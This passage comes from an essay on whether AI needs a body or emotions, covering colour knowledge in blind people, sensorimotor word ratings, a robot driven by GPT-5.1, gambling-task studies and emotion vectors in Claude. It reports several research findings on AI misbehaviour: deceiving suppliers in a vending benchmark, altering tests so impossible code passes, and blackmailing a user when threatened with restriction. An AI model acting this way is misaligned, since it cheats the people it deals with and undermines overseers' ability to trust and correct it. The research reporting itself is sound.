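People's writing contains a good deal of information about the physical world that they didn't set out to teach. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan 2021) gives the example of one sentence saying that Southern cooking uses green tomatoes and another saying that it uses unripe tomatoes. Neither explains that unripe tomatoes are green, but a learner who reads both can connect the two words without ever seeing a tomato. Distributional theories of meaning generalise this idea. *Words and Worlds Both*, a paper on how people process meaning, points out that "apple" and "peach" both occur with "sweet", "juicy" and "round", so a learner can connect them even if they never appear in the same sentence. People use the words this way because the fruits really are sweet, juicy and round, so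 patterns of word use partly reflect patterns in the world.

### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a good test of how much language can teach, because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about it. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan measured what text contains about colour by turning each word into a list of numbers that reflects the company it keeps. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, for how often a word occurs near "fire" and near "ice". (These counts are invented. The real lists had 300 numbers, which software learned from the text.)

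| Word | Near "fire" | Near "ice" |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | 3 |
| red | 4 | 2 |
| blue | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (2, −2), the direction from cold to hot. A colour's hotness score is the cosine of the angle between its list and this direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Red scores 4 / (√8 × √20), or about 0.32, and blue scores about −0.32. Red scores as the hotter colour even if "red" and "hot" never occur together.

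The researchers compared such scores with how 20 sighted people and 12 people blind from birth rated nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe. When the lists came from American fiction, a score one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.68 standard deviations higher among sighted people and 0.46 among blind people. Fiction predicted the ratings better than a collection of web text about ten times as large, perhaps because novels contain more idioms such as turning green with jealousy. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues 2018) also found a weaker effect among blind people: those blind from an early age judged red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

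These are only associations, and someone could learn them without understanding colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested understanding more directly. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as the usual colour of a banana, while almost all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, and were less sure about two books. They also made similar judgements about objects from an imaginary island, which neither group could have read about. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (Neuroscience News) reports that sighted people said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind people said they are black to absorb heat. That answer is wrong, but the reasoning is sensible.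 The blind participants had learned more from language about how colour works than about which things have which colour.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 blind and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours various products would have. Some products, such as a book of fairy tales, have a reason to be colourful, while others, such as painkillers, do not. The two groups gave very similar estimates, and those from a version of GPT-4 that took only text were close to both.

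The case of blind people counts strongly against the view that a person must see colours to reason about them. But blind people have bodies and other senses, and they learned to talk among people and things, so their case cannot show how much a learner with no senses could pick up, and language models are a better test of that.

### Ratings of thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, do not concern a sense or a movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body. For example, raters judged how much they experience a flower by smelling it. The other five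 concern actions with the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso. The researchers gave four models the same instructions as people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

Since people disagree about such things, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. The four models did not fall short in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group of features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The researchers concluded that language alone gives a poor account of sensation and especially of movement, possibly because people seldom describe their movements.

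All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. On sight, touch and actions with the hands, it agreed with individual people more than they agreed with each other. Training on images may explain part of this. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate most closely with sight, and the strength of this association accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. However, the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies had not published enough detail to separate the causes.

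Learning from images is not enough by itself. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images, did very badly on the same kind of test, and its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, then trained it on human ratings of 2,358 English words. On the words used for evaluation, its overall match with people's ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training it on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved its English ratings of movement, but training it on questions and answers hardly improved its ratings.

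A few thousand rated words contain little information about the world, so the model probably had much of the relevant knowledge already and learned how to express it as ratings. Text certainly contains some of that knowledge. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), a simple statistical method predicted human ratings from patterns of word use with an average correlation of 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. A model may therefore score low on a rating test because it uses the scale badly, even if it has the knowledge.

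Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, ran a similar test on 21 newer models than those Xu and colleagues used, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 751 nouns and 14 features. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better. Two small Gemma models, which the researchers studied in more detail, were still far below the human level on sensory features.

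The same models did much worse when the researchers asked them to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Even when they mentioned the senses about as often as people, they did so for different words. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.38, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. So models can judge how closely a word is connected with emotion, but they mention emotion less often than people do when nobody asks about it. This is good evidence that their concepts are organised differently from human ones, but weaker evidence that they lack the concepts, because what someone mentions first is not all they know. The training that turns a model into an assistant also contributes to the difference, since models without it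 were moderately closer to people.

### "This" and "that" across a table

Ratings show what a model can report about the senses, but not whether it can work out where things are. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, tested the latter using the words "this" and "that". You and another person stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each of you and one in the middle. One of you says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate". After someone has eaten the fruit, the question is which plates are left. The possible answers are the plate near you, the plate near the other person, the one in the middle, and "all of the above", and more than one can be chosen.

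The full study collected 6,400 answers from 320 people, half English speakers and half Chinese speakers, and tested five models. The table shows how often people and GPT-5.1 gave the answer that fits if "this" means the plate nearest the speaker and "that" means the one furthest away.

| Instruction | English speakers | Chinese speakers | GPT-5.1 in English | GPT-5.1 in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
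| You say "this" | 76.5% | 84.5% | 72% | 80% |
| You say "that" | 81.5% | 52% | 30% | 24% |
| The other person says "this" | 62.5% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| The other person says "that" | 64% | 53% | 30% | 48% |

At least for GPT-5.1, the results for "this" do not support Wang and colleagues' broad conclusion that the models do not understand the contrast between near and far. GPT-5.1 came close to English speakers even when it had to take the other person's position, which over a third of the English speakers failed to do. "That" is more ambiguous, because it rules out the nearest plate but could mean either of the others. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered only that the plate near you was left, a cautious but correct inference.

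"All of the above" is harder to defend as an answer, because someone in the scene has just emptied a plate. People chose it at most 1% of the time. GPT-5.1 chose it in 20% to 46% of its English answers, and Qwen3 Max in 76% to 84%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were using a strategy for multiple-choice puzzles. If so, they failed to use the scene, even if they had the relevant knowledge.

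The models also missed a difference between Chinese and English. Chinese speakers took the other person's position easily but were split over "that", while the models gave similar answers in both languages. This failure is weak evidence about the role of bodies, because Chinese and English speakers have the same kind of body. The difference comes from how each community uses its words, which a model should be able to learn from text.

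### A language model in charge of a robot

For *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), Spinelli and Martins connected GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. The robot sent the model a picture. The model wrote some brief reasoning and chose one command, either to drive forward or backward for some number of seconds or to turn by some number of degrees. The robot carried out the command and sent a new picture. The model kept all the earlier pictures and reasoning in its context. The task was to find a toy penguin and touch it or, in a harder version, knock it over.

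The robot touched the penguin in four trials out of five. In the fifth it got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensors to detect. In another five trials, it knocked the penguin over twice, found it but failed to topple it once, and never found it in the other two.

Some details of the runs are more informative than the totals. In one run, the robot drove 60 centimetres towards a penguin slightly to its left, and the penguin disappeared from the picture. The model inferred that the penguin was now further to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees left. In another run, the robot hit the penguin and the model backed it up to see whether the penguin had fallen. The penguin was still standing, so the model hit it again and checked once more. But the model often drove forward before lining the robot up, so the robot approached in a spiral. It also once lost sight of the penguin and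 went after a different one across the room.

Spinelli and Martins think these results challenge the view that physical understanding requires a body. The results do count against the claim that only a system that has moved can predict how a scene changes when it moves. But the final count included only ten trials, and the model had learned from images as well as text. The robot waited after each command, so the model never had to react in time. Separate electronics controlled the motors, so the experiment tested whether a model can decide where a body should go, not whether it can move one skilfully.

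Robot models that control movement directly need data other than text. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from web text and images and trained it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The resulting model, RT-2, represented movements as tokens, so the same network could produce either words or actions. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for an earlier model without the web training. When someone asked for the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur. But its developers reported that the web data had not given it any new movements. It could only apply the recorded movements to new objects and instructions.

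More recent systems also depend on physical data. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, though not reliably. That November the company trained a later model on the model's own attempts and human corrections, as well as on recordings. On some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled how much the robot got done per hour and roughly halved its failures. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists connecting perception and action among the field's main challenges.

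### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he pointed to the long evolution of perception and movement, which feel easy because people do them without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, so it feels hard even when the task is simple.

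Moravec's paradox still fits movement well, since AI systems prove famous conjectures while robots struggle to tidy a kitchen. It fits perception less well than it used to. Kadambi and colleagues use the term for a model's failure to recognise a human figure made of dots, but current models can describe most ordinary photographs. The paradox also doesn't explain the weakness that Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work. Models are much worse at choosing informative experiments than at writing code, even though choosing an experiment takes no physical skill.

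The history of language models also suggests a simpler explanation than evolution. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers as they tie a shoelace. If a shortage of recordings is the main problem, robots should improve steadily as companies collect more of them. Physical Intelligence found some support for this when its robots did better in unfamiliar homes as it added more homes to the training data. If robots stop improving long before they match a child's skill, Moravec's evolutionary explanation will look stronger.

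### Are a model's internal states about the world?

A model might rate words and steer robots well even if its internal states mean nothing to it, which is Harnad's worry about symbols. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer this worry in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several kinds of grounding and argue that the important one here is reference, the relation by which an internal state is about a particular thing.

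They rely on a theory that philosophers developed for animals. On this theory, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because that information was useful. For example, a frog has a state that responds to flies. The state is about flies because frogs with this state caught more food, so natural selection preserved it.

Mollo and Millière argue that training, like natural selection, can make a system's internal states refer to things in the world. When people rate a model's answers partly for accuracy, training strengthens the states that help the model get facts right. If one of these states carries information about which city is the capital of France, and training preserved it because it led to true answers about Paris, then they would say it is about Paris. They think predicting text can occasionally have the same effect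 without ratings. For example, researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that tracked the positions of the pieces because these helped it predict legal moves. On this view, a system needs neither a body nor senses for its states to refer to things, and adding a camera does not guarantee that they will.

The main objection is that training selects for approval rather than truth. Raters reward answers that seem right to them, and they sometimes prefer a flattering mistake. The state might then be about what people say or like to hear about Paris, rather than about the city. Mollo and Millière can reply that approval usually depends on truth when raters check the facts, so truth is part of why the state survived training. This is plausible for well-known facts, but less so for subjects on which raters can't tell a good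 answer from a bad one. Training on programs that must pass tests avoids the problem, because success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it connects a model's states to software more than to cities or tomatoes.

Defenders of the borrowing argument will add that the model is connected to Paris only through people who have seen or heard of it. But most people's connection to ancient Rome is also indirect, and they can still think about it. Even if Mollo and Millière are right, their argument is about reference, and a state can refer to coffee without including anything of how coffee smells.

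### What still takes a body

The evidence counts most clearly against the claim that a learner can acquire concepts of physical things only by using its own body. Models without bodies can judge which words relate to sight or touch, and GPT-5.1 can work out where a toy has gone after a robot moves. The evidence that text alone is enough is weaker, because most current models have also learned from images, and the text-only models in the study by Xu and colleagues fell short of people on every sense and every kind of movement. Defenders of grounding can still argue that a complete concept of a flower needs some contact with flowers. But photographs seem to supply part of that contact, which makes it much harder to argue that it has to come through a living body.

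The claim that physical skill needs physical feedback has held up well. A description of how to pour milk leaves out most of what a hand has to do as the carton gets lighter, and small errors add up unless something corrects them. Robots have learned such skills from recordings of movement and from their own attempts, not from reading. The feedback could come partly from a simulator, and the robot does not have to be alive or built like a human. A model trained without any data from robots or simulators would refute the claim if it tied a shoelace on its first attempt with an unfamiliar mechanical hand.

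## Do language models decide without emotion, or do they have a substitute?

Damasio's patient Elliot could list the options in a situation as well as anyone but could not choose sensibly among them. A language model seems likely to have the same problem, because it has learned a great deal about the world but has no heart or gut to signal that an option is bad. If every intelligent system needs such signals, models should do badly at the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Damasio's group used to test patients like Elliot.

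### Five models play the Iowa Gambling Task

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with 360 people on three psychological tests, with 120 people taking each test. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The people took the tests at two Chinese universities and were 19 years old on average. In case the tests were in the models' training data, the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs. The gambling task kept its basic structure, with decks A and B bad and C and D good.

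All five models beat the people. Claude had the highest median score, o4-mini was the most consistent, and every model except GPT-4o came close to two standard strategies that a simple program can follow. For each deck, a program using the first strategy, called upper confidence bound, computes

average result so far + c × √(ln t / n)

and draws from the deck with the highest total. Here t is the number of cards drawn from all the decks, n is the number drawn from this one, and c is a constant that determines how adventurous the program is. Suppose that c is 100 and the program has drawn 50 cards. Deck B has lost an average of $25 over 20 cards, so its total is −25 + 44 = 19. Deck D has gained an average of $10 over only five cards, so its total is 10 + 88 = 98, and the program draws from D. The other strategy, epsilon-greedy, usually draws from the deck with the best average and occasionally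 picks one at random. Both strategies put a value on each deck, but nobody would say that a program following either of them has emotions.

The models also chose differently from people. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, where penalties are rare, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C, where they are frequent but small. The two decks are equally good, so neither preference is a mistake. Li and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices. Its loss-aversion parameter measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. Every language model except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to losses than people did. This isn't evidence of fear, because a program with a cautious formula could make the same choices as a frightened player.

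The second test was a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four of the models beat people at it and DeepSeek-R1 matched them, but Elliot had passed that test easily too.

In the third test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet part of their score on the colour of the box that hides a coin. All the models nearly always picked the more likely colour. People bet about a quarter of their score when the odds were 6 to 4 and much more when they were 9 to 1. The models adjusted their bets less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. At 6 to 4, the highest permitted bet, 95%, gains 19% of the score on average (0.95 × (0.6 − 0.4)), so these two models had the highest scores. But the same bet loses nearly everything four times in ten, so someone betting real savings would have good reason to bet less.

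In 2008 Luke Clark and colleagues gave this test to patients with brain damage. Patients with ventromedial damage, like Elliot's, bet more than healthy people whatever the odds, and those with damage to the insula, which receives signals from the body, did not adjust their bets to the odds. On this test o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 behaved rather like Damasio's patients, although they had done better than healthy people on the Iowa task. This gives Damasio some support, but a player who cares only about the average score would also bet this way.

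### A written record in place of hunches

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones, but their age matters less than how they played. Before every choice, the prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results. Human players saw each card's result and their running total, but had to remember their earlier choices and results. With the full list, a model can calculate each deck's net result, at least approximately, which nobody could do from memory in the original game. The models therefore had less need for the hunches that help people who have lost track of the evidence.

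Even so, a list of results seems to have been enough for the models to choose well. Damasio's group concluded from its patients that knowledge may not be enough without emotional signals, and the models' performance counts against applying that conclusion to machines.

A defender of Damasio could argue that a card game with a written record does not test what went wrong in Elliot's life, and that models would fail at longer, messier tasks. Or they could argue that the models do have emotional signals, which work without a body.

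### A year of running a vending machine

Elliot lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, so a simulated business is closer to his problem than a card game is. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, honest ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

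*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested several early models on the first version of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them. The models resemble Elliot in that they knew how to run a shop but could not reliably keep one running.

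Newer models are much steadier. GPT-6 Astra has the best average on Andon Labs' leaderboard, at $15,515. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second in September with $14,428. The leading models tend to keep working at the same rate all year, and they get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Elliot, by contrast, did not keep his affairs in order or avoid bad partners.

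It is harder to judge how good these results are. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's average. That estimate is not a score from someone who played. Without scores from healthy people and from patients like Elliot, we can't tell which group the models resemble.

The score also measures only money. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in bargaining, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In a person, this would count as bad judgement or worse, but it does not lower the final balance if the supplier never finds out.

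A model may also do badly because it has guessed that it is in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a benchmark where models run a vending machine for a year. It remembered details from the benchmark's paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. This could reflect poor judgement of risk, or a reasonable lack of interest in customers it believed to be fictional.

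A test with real money avoids that problem. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses at the end of November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Together they made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's businesses, whose ideas included translations and funeral programmes. Astra's businesses sold nothing but lost the least, $89 on average, because they spent little.

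Three days is far too short to judge a business, and many human founders would also have lost money. But the results fit with Epoch AI's tests, in which Hong found that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on real work. Models often struggle with open-ended decisions, perhaps because they lack emotional signals or because their training contained few decisions of this kind. Scores can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked inside a model.

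### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report the most detailed search for something like emotion in a language model. They work at Anthropic, and they studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a list of 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and proceeded as follows:

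1. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. They ran the stories through the network and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. From the average for one emotion, they subtracted the average for all of them, which left what was distinctive about that emotion.
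4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each emotion is a vector, which can be thought of as a direction. If the activations had only two numbers, and their average was (5, 2) for stories about fear and (3, 3) for all the stories, the vector for fear after the third step would be (5, 2) − (3, 3) = (2, −1). Any other text activates this vector to the extent that the model's activations for that text point in the same direction.

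The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great because they have taken Tylenol and all their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 and changed nothing else, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers of the network.

To find out whether the vectors affect what the model chooses, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. They then measured how strongly each description activated each vector. Activities that activated "blissful" more had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71),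 and those that activated "hostile" more had lower ones (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influence the choice or only correlate with it, the researchers added a vector to the network's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities, which is called steering. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If an activity had been chosen half the time, the first change would raise that to 77% and the second would lower it to 15%. Across the 35 vectors the researchers tried, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also had the largest effects.

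This closely resembles what Damasio thought a somatic marker does. As the model reads an option, an internal state forms that is similar to its response to good or bad situations, and this state influences the choice. No body is involved, but Damasio had allowed for that with his "as if" loop, although in that loop the human brain simulates a body that the person has.

### Desperation, cheating and blackmail

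Emotion vectors also influence what Claude does under pressure. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, an essay by the neuroscientist Nicole Rust, describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed it had used much of its computing budget for a task. Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and went on to the remaining work. This is roughly the interrupting function that Herbert Simon attributed to emotion.

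In other cases the "desperate" vector accompanied bad behaviour. When the researchers asked for code that was impossible to write, Claude sometimes altered the tests the code had to pass instead of admitting that it could not be done, which developers call reward hacking. The vector was more active when this happened, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude also cheated where it normally would not. In a scenario given to an early, unreleased version of the model, a threat to restrict its abilities activated the vector, and the model responded by threatening to reveal a user's affair. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors also influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail. Activating the vectors for the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with false statements.

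These experiments show that the vectors affect decisions, but not that the model needs them to decide well. Damasio's evidence came from people who had lost most of their emotion, whereas steering mostly strengthens an emotion. People who are overwhelmed by joy or desperation also decide badly, which is consistent with Damasio's view.

The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the phrase the model is reading or about to write, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or Claude itself. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that could serve as Claude's mood. The model may be able to keep track of an emotional state without such a pattern, because it can refer back to earlier tokens through attention. The researchers say their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

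Rust goes a little further and argues that something like emotion can exist without feeling, because Claude has the first and there is no evidence that it has the second. But the lack of evidence that Claude feels does not show that it doesn't. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, also says in its summary *How Emotions Affect LLMs* that it is debatable whether such models can teach us about biological brains.

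Even with these limits, the study means we can't assume that the five models beat people at the Iowa task without functional emotion, because a model that reads a list of heavy losses may well activate "afraid" or something similar. To find out, researchers would have to look at a model's activations while it played.

### Artificial somatic markers

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to give a model the markers it might lack. He points out that emotion vectors are active only while a model is processing text, so they disappear when a conversation ends. A memory system that stores a written summary keeps the facts but not the emotional state. Glover likens a model that has this kind of memory to one of Damasio's patients.

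He used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with a billion weights. He applied a tool that separates a network's activations into recognisable components, and found 310 that were active on emotional text but hardly at all on neutral text. When the model processed a description of an experience, he saved the components most distinctive of it. When the model later processed a similar situation, he added them back into its activations. He calls this added signal an echo.

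In Glover's main test, the model had to choose between two paths. Travellers on the blue path had suffered injuries, breakdowns and delays, while those on the red path had arrived safely. The model chose with or without a written description of what had happened before, and with or without the echo.

| What the model had | Glover's comparison | Chose the good path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A person with amnesia | 20% |
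| Echo only | None in nature | 22% |
| Written description only | A patient with ventromedial damage | 52% |
| Both | A healthy person | 80% |

Glover concludes that the echo helps the model act on knowledge it already has but is useless without that knowledge, and he takes this to replicate Damasio's central finding. The pattern fits Damasio's theory, but there are good reasons to doubt Glover's interpretation.

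The model strongly preferred the colour blue and tended to pick whichever path came first. When the blue path came first, it chose well 10% of the time with the description alone and 70% with both the description and the echo. Each percentage in the table combines 20 responses with blue first and 20 with red first, so when the red path came first, the model must have chosen well about 95% of the time with the description alone and about 90% with both. The echo therefore helped only when the model had to overcome both biases. It may have strengthened the model's knowledge of the danger, or it may have disrupted the biases so that the model could use that knowledge. Combining the description with an unemotional signal of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations, but Glover's four conditions do not include this combination.

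The echo also had no effect on decisions below a certain strength, and at the strength Glover used, about half the responses drifted into unrelated stories. The model made a single choice between two paths, so it didn't have to learn from wins and losses as players of the Iowa task do.

A second experiment shows more clearly what the echo adds. The model "remembered" being robbed, bitten and injured in a warehouse district, then continued a story set somewhere else. Another company's model, which was not told the conditions, rated how threatening each continuation was from 1 to 10. For a dark residential street, the average was 3.45 with no memory, 4.88 with the echo, 6.60 with the written description and 7.33 with both. The echo therefore carried some information about danger, but less than a few sentences of text did.

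The models that Li and colleagues tested are far larger than Gemma 3 1B, and they acted on written records without any echo. Glover suggests that a larger model might need only a much weaker echo. It might also need none, either because it can act on knowledge alone or because reading the record recreates the emotional state.

### Emotions that a model describes

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to induce emotion through text in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They had four small models imagine a scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, then play the Iowa task. On average, the scenes made no significant difference to how well the models played, whereas in a 2008 study, people in a happy mood improved faster early in the game.

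Anger had an effect in some cases. GPT-oss-20b was less likely to recover from a bad start when it was "angry", and another model settled on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier. But with the same prompting method, anger made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were several models and prompting methods, and the effects went in opposite directions. The scene also appeared only once, before the first card, so 100 rounds of wins and losses could easily have outweighed its effect.

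*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect with a different game. A player sees someone divide 30 points unfairly with a third person and can give up some of their own points to wipe out the divider's share. GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished more often when the researchers asked them to rate their emotions before deciding. People did too, but the effect was larger in three of the four models. The number of points they had to give up also affected the models' decisions less than people's.

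These emotions may have mattered more than the scene in the study by Ho and colleagues because they were about the decision itself and the model stated them just before deciding. But a model that has just written that it is furious is likely to continue in character, so this is weak evidence that an internal state drove the choice. Emotions also don't improve a system's decisions if they lead it to punish almost regardless of the loss.

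### Value functions

Another proposal leaves emotion words aside and looks for something that serves the same function as emotion. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever described a patient much like Elliot, who had lost his emotions to brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but needed hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever wondered what this implied about the role of emotion in making people effective. Patel said the missing thing sounded like a value function.

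In machine learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can still expect from its present situation. If V(s) is the estimate for a situation s, the agent can compare it with what happens next:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is its new situation. A positive δ means things are going better than expected. Suppose a vending-machine agent expects to earn another $10,000 this year. Then its main supplier goes bankrupt, and the estimate falls to $7,000. No money has changed hands that day, so r is 0 and δ is −$3,000. The agent doesn't have to wait for the year-end accounts to learn that relying on one supplier was a mistake.

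Sutskever gave a similar example. A model working on a mathematics problem may follow one approach for a thousand steps before concluding that it is hopeless. Without a good value function, the model gets a training signal only when it submits a final answer. A good value function could provide a signal as soon as the model reaches that conclusion, so training could discourage the original decision to try the approach.

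Value functions fit some of the facts about emotion well. Disappointment and relief seem to register a change in prospects much as δ does. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that cells releasing the chemical dopamine behave as if they were signalling such an error. They fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward and less when an expected one doesn't arrive. Many of these cells connect to the striatum, the region that Maia and McClelland thought might explain the patients' behaviour without signals from the body.

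But a single number leaves out much of what emotions do. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, yet fear makes people retreat and anger makes them attack. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors differed most in how pleasant the emotion was, but this accounted for only 26% of the variation. A value function also does not explain how emotion redirects attention or changes the way someone thinks, which is what Minsky cared about.

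Sutskever suggested that emotions built in by evolution might adjust people's value functions, but he did not claim that emotions and value functions are the same. He also suggested that these emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. They can still mislead, as hunger does when food is plentiful. He thought that a value function helps an AI system learn faster, but that the system could eventually learn the same things without one.

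DeepSeek-R1 supports that last point. Its developers trained it without a separate value function. They had it attempt each problem several times and rewarded the attempts that scored above their average, so good early steps in a failed attempt were penalized as much as the mistake that ruined it. R1 still beat people at the Iowa task. It may have learned to estimate its chances of success anyway. When Patel asked whether models might pick up something like a value function from text, Sutskever said it was possible but not obvious.

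### What a substitute would vindicate

Damasio argued that people need a way to narrow their options before they reason about them, and evidence from AI suggests that machines do too. The simple strategies for the Iowa task keep a value for each deck, AlphaZero learned to predict who would win, and Claude's preferences depend on states that distinguish good from bad.

That is only the claim that deciding needs valuation, which engineers knew long before *Descartes' Error*. The draughts program that beat a former Connecticut champion in the 1960s had learned to improve its own method of scoring positions. Damasio's more distinctive claim was that the values come from the feelings and regulation of a living body. Even if that is true of people, a substitute that gets its values from test results or human ratings is evidence against its being a requirement for all intelligence.

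He could reply that the substitute comes from humans. Sofroniew and colleagues think that Claude learned its emotion concepts from human writing, because a model that can represent fear and jealousy can more easily predict what a frightened or jealous person will do next. This reply is fair for emotion vectors but not for AlphaZero, which learned without human games. However, chess is much simpler than Elliot's life.

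A third claim, between these two, is that deciding well in open-ended situations requires functional emotion and not just a running estimate of success. Nobody has settled this, but researchers could test it with a version of Elliot's injury. They could suppress the emotion vectors in a current model, then give it both a set of reasoning problems and a year with the vending machine. If it solved the problems as well as before but ruined the business, that would strongly support the third claim, at least for models that learn from human text. If it did both as well as before, the vectors would be unnecessary. If it failed at both, the researchers would probably have damaged something more general than emotion.

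## What follows for predicting what AI systems will want

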